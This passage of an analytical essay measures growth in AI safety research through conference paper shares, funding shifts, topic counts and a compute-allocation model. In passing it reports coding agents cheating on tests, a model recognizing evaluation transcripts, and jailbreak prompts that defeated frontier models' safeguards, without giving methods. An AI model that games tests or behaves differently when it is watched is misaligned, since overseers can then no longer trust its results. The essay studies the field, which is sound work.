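The result depends on the definition of safety and the set of papers counted. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition and covers all kinds of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety papers appeared from 2018 to 2023 and that annual output rose by 312 percent. Other AI research grew too, so safety remained at about 2 percent of the total, the same share that ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had reported a year earlier. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance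 Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12 percent.

These shares can all be right, because safety research has grown quickly in the part of AI that studies large models but much less quickly relative to AI research as a whole. ETO's figures also stop in 2023, just before the sharpest rise at the conferences.

Counts of companies' publications are less informative. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke classified publications by title and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that the count missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, and that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. A company could double its secret capability research without changing its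 published safety share.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

The conference figures can be used to look for a break after a particular jump. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, too late to affect that year's papers. Over any two years,

annual growth in share = (later share / earlier share)^(1/2) − 1

Safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 0.71 percent in 2020 to 0.96 percent in 2022, growing 16 percent a year. It then rose to 4.15 percent in 2024, growing 108 percent a year. If the share had kept growing at the earlier rate, the 2024 conferences would have accepted about 116 safety papers instead of 370.

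No other jump has been followed by such a large rise in safety's share. The share was no higher in 2021 than in 2020, the year of GPT-3. It kept rising after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, but much more slowly than in the year before, by 46 percent in 2025 and 37 percent in 2026. The papers at the 2026 conferences in the table were written too early to respond to Claude Mythos Preview.

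The break after 2022 is real, but ChatGPT may not have caused it. GPT-4, the pause letter and the first safety institutes all followed within a year of ChatGPT's release. Meta also released its first Llama model in February 2023, which gave university researchers a capable model whose internals they could study. Some researchers may have started describing their reliability work as safety once the topic became popular, and a classifier that uses only abstracts would count this relabeled work as growth in safety research.

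The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in November 2022, and AI safety lost a charitable fund that had listed $18.7 million in grants to the field in about six months. Any comparison of safety funding before and after that month therefore reflects both events.

Funding for safety work can also rise and fall with the AI industry without anyone changing their mind about risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. An impressive model raises the value of AI companies, which makes these donors richer and lets them give more. A crash would make them poorer and could cut safety budgets, while models already in use stayed just as dangerous.

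### Where the work went

The classifier also gave each of the 2,328 safety papers one main topic. These are some of the totals for 2019 to 2026:

| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand hostile inputs | 298 |
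| Red-teaming | Provoke harmful behavior to find weaknesses | 286 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models that know more than people do | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch models for signs of misbehavior | 53 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theory of ideal agents | 27 |
| AI control | Get safe work from models that may be untrustworthy | 9 |

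Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Evaluations and monitoring were almost absent in the early years.

Counts of conference papers understate the amount of work on some topics. AI control has only nine papers, yet Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, which developed the idea, more than $25 million from 2021 to 2023. Much of the work on AI control appears in blog posts and reports instead. The mismatch is even larger for evaluations, which received about $97 million in recorded grants and public funding, compared with about $1 million for interpretability. Most of the $97 million went to new government institutes, and the tally counted their entire budgets as evaluation funding. Interpretability depends more on companies and universities, whose spending doesn't appear as grants. Neither papers nor grants alone reliably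 show which topics are neglected.

### Why people changed direction

In a post explaining why Coefficient Giving is spending more, its head of AI grantmaking reports now expecting transformative AI sooner, citing rapid progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal use of the tools. A jump in agents' abilities was therefore one cause of the increase. Another reason given in the post is that new donors may soon arrive and organizations need time to prepare for their money. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, and progress in coding agents doesn't explain that growth.

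MIRI instead moved away from technical research. It had worked on mathematical theory for most of its history, but in 2024 it made communications and policy its priorities, saying that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Faster AI progress can lead groups to leave technical research as well as to enter it. Agent foundations lost its main institution, although nobody had solved its problems or shown them to be unimportant.

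Gleave, who leads the safety research group FAR.AI, describes an "explosion of interest" since the group's first alignment workshop, held a few months after ChatGPT's release. The December 2025 workshop drew over 300 people. This growth fits the conference figures, but we can't tell from it what attendees would have studied otherwise.

These accounts come from people already committed to safety, who produced a shrinking share of the papers. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had an identifiable link to a safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available. Most of the growth came from other researchers, and no broad survey appears to have asked them why they took up the subject. Some may have worried about GPT-4, and others may have wanted jobs in the field or found language models interesting to study.

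Research agendas also end for reasons unrelated to their merits. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early center for research on long-term risks, closed in April 2024, a month before OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Research on scalable oversight continued elsewhere. Learning from human feedback became less prominent as a safety topic because it succeeded commercially. Papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but most developers now treat it as an ordinary part of building a chatbot.

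### Should each jump have brought a larger response?

One argument for a much larger response is that safeguards still fail. Within a week or two of testing, FAR.AI found prompts that defeated the protections of both Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 every time. Gleave adds that developers have no reliable way to prevent even flagrant misbehavior, such as coding agents cheating on tests. Competition makes voluntary increases in safety work difficult. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety.

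*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what a larger commitment might achieve. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the total risk of catastrophe while limiting the loss of services to customers and the delay to new capabilities. Taking computing power from customers does not delay new capabilities, but taking it from capability research does, which gives safety researchers more time and makes customers wait longer for better models.

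In the main version of the model, early safety work paid for by customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. If *H* is the total risk accumulated over time, then

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*)

so *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Safety work removes about half of the accumulated risk either way. That figure depends on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, so it is not a forecast. Gan's more useful result is about timing. Committing computing power before anyone knows which safety methods will work costs little in the model, unless the safety research also speeds up capabilities.

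That result also supports people who favor steady programs over a new response to each model. Their best example is interpretability. Researchers published influential work on it in March 2020, before GPT-3, and continued through several generations of models. In 2026, Anthropic used a method from this research to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts that the model recognized it was being tested. A team formed after that model appeared would have had no time to develop the method.

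Rapid expansion also causes problems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. According to Manifund, the head of the organization that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delayed decisions. Coefficient Giving says staff time, more than money, limits how much good it can do.

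The first view would be more likely if safeguards kept failing in the same ways on each new model, especially if well-funded teams could have fixed those failures. The second would be more likely if projects started in response to one model were usually useless by the next. Superalignment's early end is a poor example of this because OpenAI withheld the team's resources. Chain-of-thought monitoring is evidence against a strict version of the second view, since much of its value came from adapting quickly to reasoning models.

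The record supports larger and earlier funding for safety work. Safety's share of conference papers stayed at 1 percent or less for two years after GPT-3, and the largest increase in philanthropic money came only in 2026. New researchers need years of training, so money that arrives after a jump mostly helps with later models. Reacting quickly to a jump works better for small teams that already have the skills, or for narrow efforts such as Project Glasswing, than for setting the whole field's budget.
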